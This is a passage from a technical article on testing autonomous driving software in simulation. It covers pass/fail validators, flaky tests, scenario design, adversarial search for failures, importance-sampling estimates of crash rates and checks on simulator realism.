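after every simulation step:
    gap = distance from front bumper to stop line
          (negative once the car is past the line)
    if the pedestrian is on the crossing:
        if not seen:
            seen = true
            applies = (gap >= speed * 1 + speed^2 / (2 * 4))
        if applies and gap < 0:
            failed = true

at the end of the run:
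    if not applies:  return "not tested"
    if failed:       return "fail"
    return "pass"
```

Caroline's validators returned only true or false. The third result here covers runs in which the pedestrian never appears, perhaps because of a typing error in the scenario, or appears too late for the car to stop. With only two possible results, those runs would count as passes.

At 36 km/h, or 10 m/s, the car needs 22.5 metres under this rule. It has 30 metres, so the test applies. In run A the car starts braking at 3 m/s² after one second, and in run B it starts braking at 4 m/s² after two seconds.

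| Time | Pedestrian on crossing | Run A: speed | Run A: gap | Run B: speed | Run B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Yes | 10 m/s | 30.0 m | 10 m/s | 30.0 m |
| 1 s | Yes | 10 m/s | 20.0 m | 10 m/s | 20.0 m |
| 2 s | Yes | 7 m/s | 11.5 m | 10 m/s | 10.0 m |
| 3 s | Yes | 4 m/s | 6.0 m | 6 m/s | 2.0 m |
| 4 s | Yes | 1 m/s | 3.5 m | 2 m/s | −2.0 m |
| 5 s | Yes | 0 m/s | 3.3 m | 0 m/s | −2.5 m |
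| 7 s | No | 0 m/s | 3.3 m | 0 m/s | −2.5 m |

Run A passes, but run B fails at about 3.4 seconds, when the bumper crosses the line. If the crossing begins three metres beyond the line, the car in run B hits nobody, so a validator that checked only for collisions would pass the run.

This validator can miss failures too. A car that stopped well short of the line and never moved again would pass, so the test also needs a validator like *DestinationReachedReporter*, with a time limit.

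### Object lists or raw data, replay or closed loop

Testers have to choose where in the software chain to feed in simulated data. Caroline's team gave its decision software a list of objects and their positions. Such tests are quick, and a failure points to the decision software because the perception software isn't involved. But they miss any failure that begins in perception. A test with a clean object list, in which a pedestrian is always labeled a pedestrian, would never have triggered the repeated reclassification in Tempe. Testers could have exposed that weakness by corrupting the list so that the object's label switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Tests with raw sensor data run the real perception software, so they can produce such errors without testers scripting them, but they need more computing power.

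Testers also choose between a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what its sensors receive next, and an open-loop test, which replays a recording. Replay uses real sensor data and suits perception tests, because detecting a pedestrian in an image doesn't alter the image. But as Berger and Rumpe point out, a recording doesn't respond to the car's actions, so it can't be used to test the rest of the processing chain.

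Suppose the team records run B, corrects the late braking, and replays the recording to the new software, which would now drive as in run A. For the first second, the recorded car is where the new software would have put it. At two seconds it is 1.5 metres further forward, and at four seconds 5.5 metres. By then the recorded camera is past the stop line, which the new software would not have crossed. The software may also command harder braking because the recorded car isn't slowing as it should. A pass or fail on the later part of the replay is therefore meaningless.

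A common compromise is to let the test car move freely while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. This keeps the test car's motion consistent, but the others do not react to it. If it brakes earlier than the original car did, a recorded car behind may drive into it, and the validator will report a collision that a real driver would probably have avoided. Testers can discard the result when the test car is more than a set distance from its recorded position, or they can give the other road users simple rules for reacting.

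### How much of the car is real

Engineers name closed-loop tests after the part of the real system in the loop. Each type of test reveals faults that cheaper types miss.

| In the loop | What is real | Sensor faults | Timing faults | Actuator faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The algorithm, as a design model | Simplified noise and dropouts | Fixed delays that engineers add | Simple limits, such as weak brakes |
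| Software | The finished code, on ordinary computers | Missing, frozen or corrupt data | Late or reordered messages, if testers inject them | Mishandled fault reports; wrong commands |
| Hardware | The code on the car's own computers, often with real brake or steering parts | Bad electrical signals, lost connections | Missed deadlines, busy networks, clock errors | Slow or stuck parts |
| Vehicle | The whole car, with simulated traffic | Misaligned or dirty sensors, if the real ones are in use | Delay through the whole chain | The car's true braking and steering response |

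Most automated acceptance tests run at the software level, because ordinary computers are cheap and a team can use hundreds at once. These tests do not reproduce the timing errors of a real car's sensors. On Berkeley's car, small dedicated boards time-stamped most sensor data before it reached the main computers, and a signal generator triggered the cameras. A software-level test bypasses that equipment and gives every measurement a perfect time stamp. If one sensor's clock were off by 50 milliseconds on the real car, its measurements would be 1.4 metres out of place at 100 km/h, and the perception software might detect two objects where there is one.

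Simulated time also hides slow code. *DriveBuild* (Huber, 2020), a test system from the University of Passau, makes the simulator and the driving software wait for each other at every step. A busy computer or network therefore does not affect the result, but such a simulation cannot run in real time. If the planner takes 300 milliseconds to compute a path that the car needs within 100, the simulation waits and the test passes. A team that tests in simulated time therefore needs a separate limit on computing time, measured on the car's own hardware.

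### Injecting faults

Parts rarely fail on their own during a test, so testers inject the faults. Before the run, they write down the fault, when it begins and the response they expect. They first run the scenario without the fault to make sure that the car passes. During the faulty run, they log evidence that the fault took effect, because otherwise a pass may only mean that the injection didn't work.

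Run A shows what to expect. The car reacts after one second and brakes at 3 m/s². In the table below, the software does not compensate for the fault.

| Injected fault | Gap when braking starts | Braking | Where the car stops | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | 3.0 m/s² | 3.3 m before the line | Pass |
| Messages arrive 0.2 s late | 18 m | 3.0 m/s² | 1.3 m before the line | Pass |
| Camera freezes for 0.5 s as the pedestrian steps out | 15 m | 3.0 m/s² | 1.7 m past the line | Fail |
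| Brakes deliver 80 per cent of the commanded force | 20 m | 2.4 m/s² | 0.8 m past the line | Fail |

Both failures are avoidable. After the frozen image, braking at 3.4 m/s² would be enough, and a controller that measured the car's deceleration could compensate for the weak brakes by commanding harder braking. Testers can run all four cases at the software level, but the weak brake is only a parameter in the vehicle model at that level. To find out how a real brake unit behaves when its supply voltage drops, they need to test it on a bench.

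Tests with real hardware can also start automatically. Krishnan, Kim and Kim (2026), in *ACT*, built a rig for a small wheeled robot that can run whenever a programmer proposes a change on GitHub. A motor taps the robot's bump sensors, a platform tilts it, and a camera reads its display. In one software fault, the code treated the left bump sensor as the right one, so a tap on the left appeared as a tap on the right. But when the display stayed blank, the rig could not distinguish a broken display from two broken bump sensors, because it read the sensors through the display. A rig for car parts has the same problem if it reads several signals through one component, so each important signal needs its own connection.

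### What has replaced the 2010 tools

*Towards a Review on Simulated ADAS AD Testing* (2023) found 181 simulators in the literature, with CARLA, AirSim and SUMO the most popular. Two open-source driving systems, Autoware and Baidu's Apollo, give researchers complete software to test in simulation. Both include tools for passing and recording messages, as Hesperia did.

| Job | Berger's tools | Current examples |
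|---|---|---|
| Describing roads and traffic | Hesperia's scenario language | OpenDRIVE for roads, OpenSCENARIO for traffic |
| Simulating the world | Hesperia | CARLA, MetaDrive |
| Passing messages between programs | Hesperia's shared channel | ROS 2 (Autoware), CyberRT (Apollo) |
| Recording and replaying messages | Hesperia's recorder and player | ros2 bag (Autoware), cyber_recorder (Apollo) |
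| Judging the run | Validators written in C++ | CARLA Leaderboard's built-in checks |
| Re-testing each change | CruiseControl | GitHub Actions |

Standard scenario formats let teams exchange scenarios, which Hesperia's private language did not, but they have not always included pass/fail criteria. Huber found in 2020 that neither OpenDRIVE nor OpenSCENARIO could express such criteria, and so created a language for DriveBuild that could. CARLA's Leaderboard, a public benchmark for driving software, has eleven built-in criteria, including collisions, running red lights and failure to yield to emergency vehicles. These cover far more than Berger's three validators, but a developer still has to add any other criteria that its own hazard analysis calls for.

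### When the same test passes and fails

A flaky test passes on one run and fails on another although nobody has changed the software or the scenario. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated 220 short scenarios in CARLA with TransFuser++, a leading driving program for that simulator, and 43.6 per cent of the scenarios were flaky. "No collisions with other vehicles" was among the most affected criteria. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky, but the driving program was also much simpler, so the gap isn't due to the simulators alone.

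To measure how far two runs differed, Osikowicz and colleagues compared the sensor data and the driving command at every step, scored each comparison from 0 to 1 for similarity, and multiplied the scores together. Small differences compound quickly on this measure. Ten seconds at 20 steps a second, with two comparisons per step, gives 400 scores, and if each is 0.999, their product is 0.67. The CARLA runs varied considerably within the first ten seconds.

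Some randomness is deliberate, such as when simulated drivers choose their actions by chance. Testers can repeat those choices by fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random values. Fixing the seed does not remove variation caused by the order in which a computer finishes parallel tasks. CARLA runs on a game engine, which uses parallel tasks to draw images faster. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation between CARLA runs with identical starting conditions. The tested system itself can also behave randomly. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a lift controller that makes random choices inside a perfectly repeatable simulator.

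In Apollo, repeated runs of the same scenario can give different results because the timing of messages varies. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the car usually waits behind another vehicle at a red light, but sometimes pulls up beside it, turns left from a lane meant for going straight, and hits the other vehicle. The car behaved safely in 16 of 20 runs. Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input, but in a real-time simulation it receives slightly different combinations of messages on each run.

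This example also shows why it is dangerous to dismiss a flaky test as noise. The illegal turn is a real fault that appears about one time in five. A team that ran the test once would have an 80 per cent chance of missing it, and would need 14 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Many build servers repeat a failed test and accept a later pass. With up to three attempts, this fault would get through 99 times in 100.

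Flaky tests also cause false alarms. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 per cent of test cases were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. If 10 tests in a suite of 1,000 are flaky and each fails one run in five, only about one nightly run in nine will be free of failures, even if the software is perfect. As *SensoDat* (2024) notes, such tests hold up releases without necessarily revealing a bug, and programmers who see failures most mornings will soon stop investigating them.

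The best policy is to fix the number of repeats in advance, record every result and investigate any collision, however rare. Storing the margin as well as the verdict also helps. If a car stops anywhere from 0.2 metres before the line to 0.3 metres past it, the verdict will change from run to run, but the measurements will show that the car consistently stops too late. Repeats take a lot of computing time, so Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied whether machine learning could identify flaky tests with fewer repeats. For noisy measurements, a longer observation can be enough. Krishnan and colleagues found that their motor-speed readings settled after 40 to 60 seconds, so they measured for 60.

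Another remedy is to reproduce the failure outside the simulation. Huai and colleagues record the messages that Apollo's modules exchange during a full run. For each path the planner produced, their program searches for the combination of earlier messages that the planner must have used, then runs the planner alone on that input and checks that it produces the same path. The resulting tests reproduced 658 collision failures every time and cut the time to reproduce a failure by 44 to 78 per cent. They are excellent for debugging the planner, but because they replay recorded messages, they can't show how the rest of the drive would go after a fix. Once programmers correct the first bad decision, the car would behave differently and the later messages would no longer apply, so the team still has to repeat the full scenario in closed loop.

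### Passes that hide a failure

A validator that checks for the wrong thing is harder to notice than a flaky test, because it passes every time. Caroline's simulator did not determine fault in a collision. Basarke and colleagues considered this unnecessary because Caroline's software stopped early whenever another vehicle was on a collision course, so they reasoned that any collision had to be the other vehicle's fault. This assumes that the software under test works. If a bug had prevented Caroline from stopping, the team's rule would have attributed the collision to the other car.

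Validators can also miss events that fall between two steps. At 20 steps a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres between checks, far enough to clip the corner of a parked car and be clear of it by the next check. A validator for close passes should therefore check the whole area the car sweeps through between steps.

Teams can test their validators as they test the car. They can check every new version of a validator against a set of recorded runs with known verdicts, such as runs A and B. They can also plant faults in the driving code, for example by delaying the brakes or deleting the rule for red lights, and see whether the suite detects them. If it detects 17 of 20, the team can use the other three to decide which validators or scenarios to add.

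## Choosing the scenarios and searching for failures

A team that can run thousands of simulated tests a night still has to choose which to run, because a driving system will handle most traffic situations easily. Lou, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, interviewed developers at 10 companies and surveyed 100 people who had worked on such systems. The needs they identified included faster testing and help finding unexpected situations.

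### One cut-in at three levels of detail

Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, proposed the terms that much of the field now uses. A functional scenario describes a situation in words. A logical scenario turns the words into parameters, each with a range of values, and a concrete scenario picks one value from each range. For a cut-in, they might look like this:

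| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Functional | On a motorway, a slower car moves from the next lane into the automated car's lane |
| Logical | Automated car's speed: 60 to 130 km/h. Other car: 10 to 60 km/h slower. Gap: 5 to 90 m. Sideways speed: 0.3 to 1.5 m/s |
| Concrete | Automated car's speed: 100 km/h. Other car: 30 km/h slower. Gap: 20 m. Sideways speed: 1 m/s |

Menzel and colleagues wanted three levels of description because experts need sentences to discuss hazards, engineers need ranges of values to state the conditions in which a requirement applies, and simulators need exact numbers.

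Choosing values from each range separately can produce impossible scenarios. In the table, the automated car could be travelling at 60 km/h and the other car 60 km/h slower, so the other car would be stationary and unable to change lanes. Testers have to add rules that exclude such combinations.

A logical scenario can also include probabilities, as *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) explains. A 40-metre gap may be much more common than a 10-metre one, for example. Testers can find failures without these probabilities, but they need them to estimate how often failures will happen.

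The number of tests grows very quickly with the number of parameters. The table below is based on ten values for each parameter and ten seconds per run on one computer.

| Parameters | Runs | Time on 1,000 computers |
|---|---|---|
| The four above | 10,000 | Under 2 minutes |
| Plus road curvature and grip | 1 million | 2.8 hours |
| Plus position and speed of a third car | 100 million | 12 days |
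| Plus rain and height of the sun | 10 billion | 3 years |

A third car matters in a cut-in scenario because it can block the automated car's escape. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses such a cut-in as its example, with another vehicle in the lane to the left. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) instead reduces a cut-in to two parameters, the gap and how fast it is changing. This keeps the number of runs small, but testing only those parameters can't reveal a fault that depends on a wet road.

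To run a concrete scenario, testers write it in a format their simulator can read, such as OpenSCENARIO, from the standards body ASAM. *Testing & Validation of Highly Automated Systems* (2019), the summary of ENABLE-S3, a European research project with 68 partners, described OpenSCENARIO as being at an early stage. ASAM has since added ways to specify ranges and probability distributions, so teams can exchange logical scenarios as well as concrete ones.

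### Where scenarios come from

Crash records show which situations have already hurt people. Researchers have sorted police reports into common patterns, such as a car turning across oncoming traffic, and each pattern can become a functional scenario. But the records leave out near misses and seldom give exact speeds and positions. They also mostly describe human mistakes, so they would not have suggested testing what happens when a car discards a pedestrian's previous positions each time it reclassifies her, as Uber's did.

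Recordings of ordinary traffic supply realistic values for test scenarios and show how common each value is. A 2021 University of Michigan experiment used two driving databases, one covering 34.9 million miles. Researchers selected motorway driving at 20 to 40 m/s, in daylight and on dry roads, and found about 14,000 lane changes. That is plenty for modelling ordinary cut-ins, but dangerous ones are scarce in any such collection. In *Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (2024), the cut-ins that made the tested car crash had a frequency close to zero in natural driving.

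Experts can describe hazards that nobody has recorded. The 2022 standard ISO 34502 gives them a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios. It divides hazards into those caused by surrounding traffic, by the limits of perception and by control of the vehicle itself. An expert working through a cut-in would also consider low sun behind the other car and a patch of ice under the automated one. But experts overlook things, as the gaps in Waymo's scenario set showed.

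Testers can also draw scenarios from traffic rules, writing one for each rule in which the automated car has to obey it and another in which somebody else breaks it. Teams tend to forget the second kind, and without it the tests would contain no pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Traffic rules are also little help in finding behaviour that is legal but dangerous, such as braking hard for no visible reason.

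Each source of scenarios has different gaps, so a team needs several. The team should also record where each scenario came from and which hazard it represents, so that reviewers can see which hazards have no tests.

### What coverage can measure

Testers use coverage figures to describe how much of a list their tests include. They can divide each range of values into equivalence classes, whose members should all produce the same kind of behaviour, and test combinations of classes. *Automatic Generation of Road Geometries to Create Challenging Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes this as a way to reduce the number of tests, because testing every combination of values is not feasible for highly automated cars, even in simulation.

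Combinatorial testing reduces the number of runs further. A cut-in with six parameters and five values for each has 15,625 combinations. Many faults need only two values to coincide, such as a short gap and a wet road, and 25 well-chosen runs include every pair. Covering every set of three values takes 125 runs. The 25 runs contain only a fifth of those sets, so they would probably miss a fault that needs a short gap, a wet road and a bend.

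Full combinatorial coverage can also miss what happens between the chosen values. If the tested gaps are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 metres, no run will reveal a fault that appears only between 15 and 25 metres. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites work in which an evenly spaced grid missed scenarios more critical than any it contained. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a remedy in which testers combine intervals instead of single values, then draw random values from each interval according to how common those values are in real traffic. They then group the hazardous runs and keep the centre of each group as a test. Because the centre is a typical case, it would be wise to keep the worst case in each group too.

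Coverage of the operational design domain (ODD) measures whether the tests include all the conditions in which the car is meant to drive. Two kinds of light, two kinds of weather, three speed limits and four road layouts give 48 combinations to test. Checking coverage is a good way to find gaps, such as roundabouts that nobody has tested in the rain. But a test on an empty street would be enough to cover a dry night on a 45 mph road, and Uber's car would have passed it.

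A coverage figure cannot prove that testing is complete, because people wrote the list it is measured against and may have left things out. For example, a suite can cover 100 per cent of a list that omits wheelchairs. Comparing the suite with events that nobody used to build it, as Waymo did, is more informative, but even a perfect match would not show that the suite covers future events.

Coverage also relies on the assumption that testers can infer something about similar situations from a pass. In a 2025 critique of test methods, Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving programs in simulation and found that this assumption often fails. Apollo stopped safely when braking from 30 m/s. When it started braking at 27.5 m/s, it needed 26 metres more to stop than it had needed after slowing to that speed in the first run. Autoware needed 22 metres more. Seven of the eight programs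 were inconsistent in this way when braking, and all eight were when accelerating.

Five of the eight programs also passed a difficult test and then failed an easier version of it. For these programs, engineers can't rely on their usual practice of testing the worst case and assuming that everything milder is safe. The programs come from open projects and research groups, so commercial systems may be more consistent, but a tester should check. A simple way is to repeat each hard test that the car passes, using longer gaps and slower traffic.

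### Searching for failures automatically

Testers can let a program choose each new test based on the results of earlier ones, instead of fixing all the tests in advance. They give it a logical scenario, a maximum number of runs and an objective, which is a number that gets smaller as the car gets closer to failing. A common objective is the smallest time to collision (TTC) during the run. The robustness value of a traffic rule also works well, because it shrinks towards zero before the car breaks the rule.

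An evolutionary search begins with random scenarios, keeps the most dangerous ones and combines their values to produce new ones. Suppose that the software under test reacts to a cut-in after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². The search has kept runs A and B, and exchanges their closing speeds:

| Run | Gap | Closing speed | Smallest TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 m | 10 m/s | 2.0 s |
| B | 45 m | 15 m/s | 1.9 s |
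| New run C | 30 m | 15 m/s | 0 s (crash) |
| New run D | 45 m | 10 m/s | 3.5 s |

The program keeps C, drops D and continues. It also makes small random changes to the values, since otherwise it could only recombine the ones it started with. Combining two dangerous scenarios is not guaranteed to produce a more dangerous one, but the method can be used without knowing how the driving software works.

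Bayesian search suits simulations that take a long time to run. After each run, the program updates a statistical model that predicts the objective for untried scenarios and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then chooses a scenario that is predicted to be dangerous or whose prediction is very uncertain. If it considered only the predicted danger, it would keep testing scenarios close to the first dangerous one it found.

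Both methods work best with a handful of parameters, but a long drive has many more because every other road user makes a new choice every second. Adaptive stress testing treats these choices as a sequence of moves and uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to find a sequence that makes the car fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* describes the aim as finding the most likely path to a failure. The program earns a reward for causing a failure and loses points for each unlikely move, in proportion to the logarithm of its probability.

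For example, a crash might follow from one sudden swerve with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or from three odd moves with a probability of 1 in 50 each. The swerve gets a penalty of 6.9 points, and the three moves get 11.7 in total because their combined probability is only 1 in 125,000. The program therefore ranks the swerve first, and engineers should also fix it first if the two crashes are equally severe. The ranking is reliable only if the engineers supply accurate probabilities.

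*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) points out that searches with this preference tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe, and leave the others unexplored. Testers can fix the fault and search again, or reward the search program for finding crashes unlike those it has already found.

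### Which crashes count

Search programs are good at producing crashes, but many of those crashes reveal nothing about the driving software. Li and colleagues judge test methods on effectiveness (how quickly and thoroughly they find defects, and with how few resources) and validity (whether their verdicts are right). They conclude that many methods fall short on one or both.

The most common problem is a crash that somebody else caused. Li and colleagues collected these figures from studies of several test methods:

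| Source of the tests | Crashes | Caused by other traffic, or not attributable to the tested car |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting positions, other cars at constant speed | 1,109 | 1,109 |
| AV-Fuzzer, an automated search | 192 | 151 |
| DriveFuzz, an automated search | 31 | 10 |
| CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark | 104 | 25 |

These numbers don't show how many of the crashes were unavoidable. Testers can find that out by running the same scenarios with a reference driver. In run C above, the UN's model driver would have needed a gap of about 36 metres and had only 30, so the crash counts as unavoidable under the regulation's model. The tested software needed 34 metres, so it did slightly better than the model driver.

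Li and colleagues propose calculating the hardest fair test instead of searching for it. Suppose that the automated car is 10 metres from a junction at 5 m/s and has to give way to a car approaching at 50 km/h. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², it reaches the crossing point in 1.5 seconds, during which the other car travels 21 metres. This leads to three kinds of test:

- If the other car starts less than 21 metres away, the automated car has to wait. It can stop in about 3 metres, so the test is fair.
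- Between 21 and 28 metres, it can go first if it accelerates.
- Beyond 28 metres, it can go first without changing speed, so a pass reveals little.

The calculation treats the cars as points, but a real test would add their lengths and a safety margin. The car also needs room to stop if there is a queue beyond the junction. By then it is travelling at 8 m/s, so at a deceleration of 4 m/s² it needs another 8 metres.

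All eight programs made mistakes close to the limit between waiting and going. At junctions with yield signs, one learned program, Transfuser, went when it should have waited in 71.5 per cent of the tests. These results support the method. However, it covers only simple conflicts with one approaching vehicle and assumes that other road users obey the rules, so its tests would not include a case like the pedestrian in Tempe.

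Searches also produce many copies of the same crash. DoppelTest, another automated method, generated 330 scenarios, 52 of which ended in a crash, but Li and colleagues report that only four of those crashes were distinct. The rest differed only in details that should not have affected the tested car, such as vehicles elsewhere on the road. Counting crashes would have greatly overstated the number of faults. Testers should group crashes by what went wrong in the software, fix one example from each group, and then re-run the rest.

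A search for failures in simulation can produce crashes involving traffic behaviour that never occurs on real roads. If the search can set any sideways speed, it will find crashes in which a car moves into the lane at 5 m/s, which is very hard to avoid. Limits taken from recorded driving prevent this, but testers should apply them to combinations of values as well as to single ones. Values that are realistic separately can be impossible together, such as a lorry braking hard while travelling at motorway speed on ice. A search may also find crashes caused by errors in the simulator, so testers need to check that the crashes could happen on a real road.

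### Estimating how often failures happen

Finding a failure shows that the software can fail, but not how often it will. If a search makes the car crash in 200 of 1,000 runs, the car's crash rate in ordinary driving is not therefore 20 per cent, because the search was designed to cause crashes. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. It concentrates on the third because a program that maps where failures occur and how likely they are also completes the first two.

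The simplest way to estimate the probability is plain Monte Carlo sampling. Testers draw scenarios at random, with the frequencies of real traffic, and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. For a small failure probability p and n runs, the relative error of the estimate is about

1 / √(n × p)

The error therefore depends on the number of failures testers see, about n × p. To reduce the error to 10 per cent, they need to see 100 failures. If the car fails once in a million runs, that requires 100 million runs. At ten seconds each, those runs would take 1,000 computers 12 days, and the team would have to repeat them after changing the software.

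Importance sampling reduces the work by making dangerous scenarios more common in the test than on the road, then correcting for the change. The estimate is

(1 / n) × sum of f(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Here f(x) is 1 if run x fails and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is the scenario's probability in real traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test. If the test makes a scenario 1,000 times as common as it really is, each failure in that scenario counts as a thousandth of a failure.

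Suppose that one run in 100,000 contains an abrupt cut-in, that the car fails in 10 per cent of those runs, and that it never fails otherwise. The failure probability is then one in a million per run. If testers put an abrupt cut-in into half of the runs, the car fails in 5 per cent of all runs, and each failure has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. After 1,900 runs there will be about 95 failures, and the estimate is 95 × 0.00002 / 1,900, which is one in a million. The relative error is about 10 per cent, the same as after 100 million runs with cut-ins at their original frequency.

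The method works only if the test can produce every kind of failure that real traffic can, so q(x) must be above zero wherever a failure is possible. Even that may not be enough in practice. If the car also fails once in a million ordinary runs, for a reason nobody suspected, the true failure probability becomes two in a million. But only 950 of the 1,900 runs are ordinary, so testers have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing the second fault. They will almost certainly report half the true figure, with an apparent error of 10 per cent. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that accelerated testing can produce misleading probabilities.

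Another technique, subset simulation, estimates the probability of a rare failure in stages. Testers might first estimate how often the TTC falls below four seconds, then how often it falls below three in those runs, and so on down to a crash. If each of six stages had a probability of one in ten, multiplying them would give a crash probability of one in a million. In the ideal case, about 5,400 runs per stage, or 32,000 in all, would give a 10 per cent error. This is more runs than in the importance-sampling example, but testers don't have to know in advance which scenarios are dangerous.

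### The Michigan experiments

Importance sampling is easy with one cut-in and difficult with a whole motorway, where dozens of drivers make choices every second. If testers alter the probability of every choice, the weights vary so much that a few runs dominate the estimate. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, avoided this by altering very few choices. Their method repeated four steps for every second of simulated driving:

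1. For each nearby car, the program looked up how likely real drivers were to make each of 33 moves: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 accelerations.
2. It multiplied each probability by the estimated chance that the move would cause a crash with the tested car.
3. The car with the highest total became the adversary for that second. It chose its move from a mixture of normal and dangerous behaviour, while all the other cars drove normally.
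4. The program recorded how much it had changed the probability of the adversary's move, so that it could weight any crash correctly.

It altered fewer than 2 per cent of the moves made by nearby cars. Because the mixture included normal behaviour, every move real drivers make remained possible. This protects the estimate if the program misidentifies what is dangerous.

In 2023 the group replaced the hand-built choice of adversary with a neural network (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*). Crashes are so rare that such a network learns almost nothing from ordinary driving, so they trained it only on the moments when a crash was possible. In one experiment, this removed 99.3 per cent of the data. They also tested a real Lincoln MKZ running Autoware on two tracks. The car drove on an empty road while its software received data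 about simulated vehicles as if they were there.

The table shows how many runs each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent with 90 per cent confidence.

| Experiment | Plain sampling | Accelerated | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, rule-based car, simulated motorway | 43.9 million | 87,400 | 500 |
| 2021, learned car, simulated motorway | 141 million | 23,200 | 6,000 |
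| 2023, simulated two-lane motorway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 2023, simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| 2023, real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| 2023, real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The third row agrees with the formula for plain sampling. This precision takes about 30 crashes, and the car crashed 0.158 times per million plain runs, so 30 crashes would take 190 million runs. The researchers checked their estimate by simulating 234 million plain runs, and the two methods agreed. Nobody could do that many runs with a real car, so the track results are less certain. With only 156 runs, an estimate may look stable because no rare crash with a large weight has occurred yet.

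The experiments made it practical to estimate crash rates in continuous traffic, but the estimates apply only to the simulated traffic. In the 2021 experiment, every lane change took one second. A car crossing a 3.5-metre lane in that time moves sideways at 3.5 m/s, several times as fast as in the cut-ins discussed earlier. The simulated drivers also chose their moves independently, whereas real drivers react to one another. The 2023 experiments varied only the road layout and the movement of other vehicles, leaving out weather and most of what makes perception difficult.

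More runs can't correct a wrong traffic model. In the importance-sampling example, if abrupt cut-ins really happen once in 20,000 runs instead of the assumed once in 100,000, the true failure probability is five times the estimate. Another million runs would only make the wrong estimate look more precise. Feng, Yan and colleagues compared the speeds and gaps in their simulated traffic with the recordings and found a close match. This check is necessary, but it mainly tests ordinary driving, and the estimate depends on rare behaviour. Testers should therefore recalculate the result with several plausible frequencies and report the range.

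### Adjustable difficulty and language models

Recent work gives testers more control over how hard a scenario is. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search*, from 2025, presents a method that trains surrounding vehicles to obstruct the tested car, with an adjustable difficulty setting. The experiments used settings of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.2, the surrounding vehicles change speed smoothly and hardly affect the tested car. By raising the setting gradually, testers can see where a new software version's performance begins to drop and compare it with the old version. The surrounding vehicles were trained against one driving program, so a setting of 0.5 may not be equally hard for another.

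Language models help with an earlier step, turning descriptions into scenarios. A tester can give a model a crash report or a sentence such as "a cyclist swerves round a parked van" and ask for parameter ranges or an OpenSCENARIO file. This saves a lot of tedious work and can suggest situations that the team hadn't considered. As with any other scenario, the team must check that the file runs, the movements are physically possible, the situation lies within the ODD and a good driver could avoid a crash. Some researchers also use language models to decide who was responsible for a simulated crash, but Li and colleagues note that the verdicts can differ from human reviewers' verdicts.

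The mix of scenarios a language model writes is not a reliable guide to how often each kind occurs in traffic. If a model writes ten scenarios with wrong-way drivers and ten with ordinary cut-ins, testers can use all twenty to look for failures, but they need recorded traffic to estimate how often those failures would happen on the road.

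## Checking that the simulator can be trusted

When a search program finds a crash, the fault may lie in the driving software or in the simulator, and a pass may likewise be due to either. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead. If simulated conditions are easier than real ones, the simulator gives false confidence because failures that would happen on the road don't appear. It can also raise false alarms, which lead engineers to work on defects that the real car doesn't have. Simulation credibility is the evidence that a simulator predicts real behaviour well enough to support the claim based on it.

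### What has to match

The simulated vehicle has to move like the real one. Real brakes take time to build pressure, tyres slip, and a slope changes both stopping distance and steering. Errors in modelling this motion usually appear as the wrong stopping distance or path through a bend.

Simulated sensors tend to be too perfect. CARLA, for example, produces lidar data by tracing straight rays from the sensor to the surfaces around it. On a real road, spray scatters some laser pulses and dark paint absorbs others. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) notes that simulators often leave out delay, drift in motion sensors, and satellite signals that bounce off buildings.

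One simple way to check a simulated lidar is to count its points. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) uses the fall in point density with distance. A lidar's beams spread out, so the number that hit an object is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its distance. If 200 points land on a pedestrian at 20 metres, about 50 should land at 40 metres and 12 or 13 at 80 metres. If the simulator still puts 30 points on the pedestrian at 80 metres, the perception software will have an easier task in simulation than on the road.

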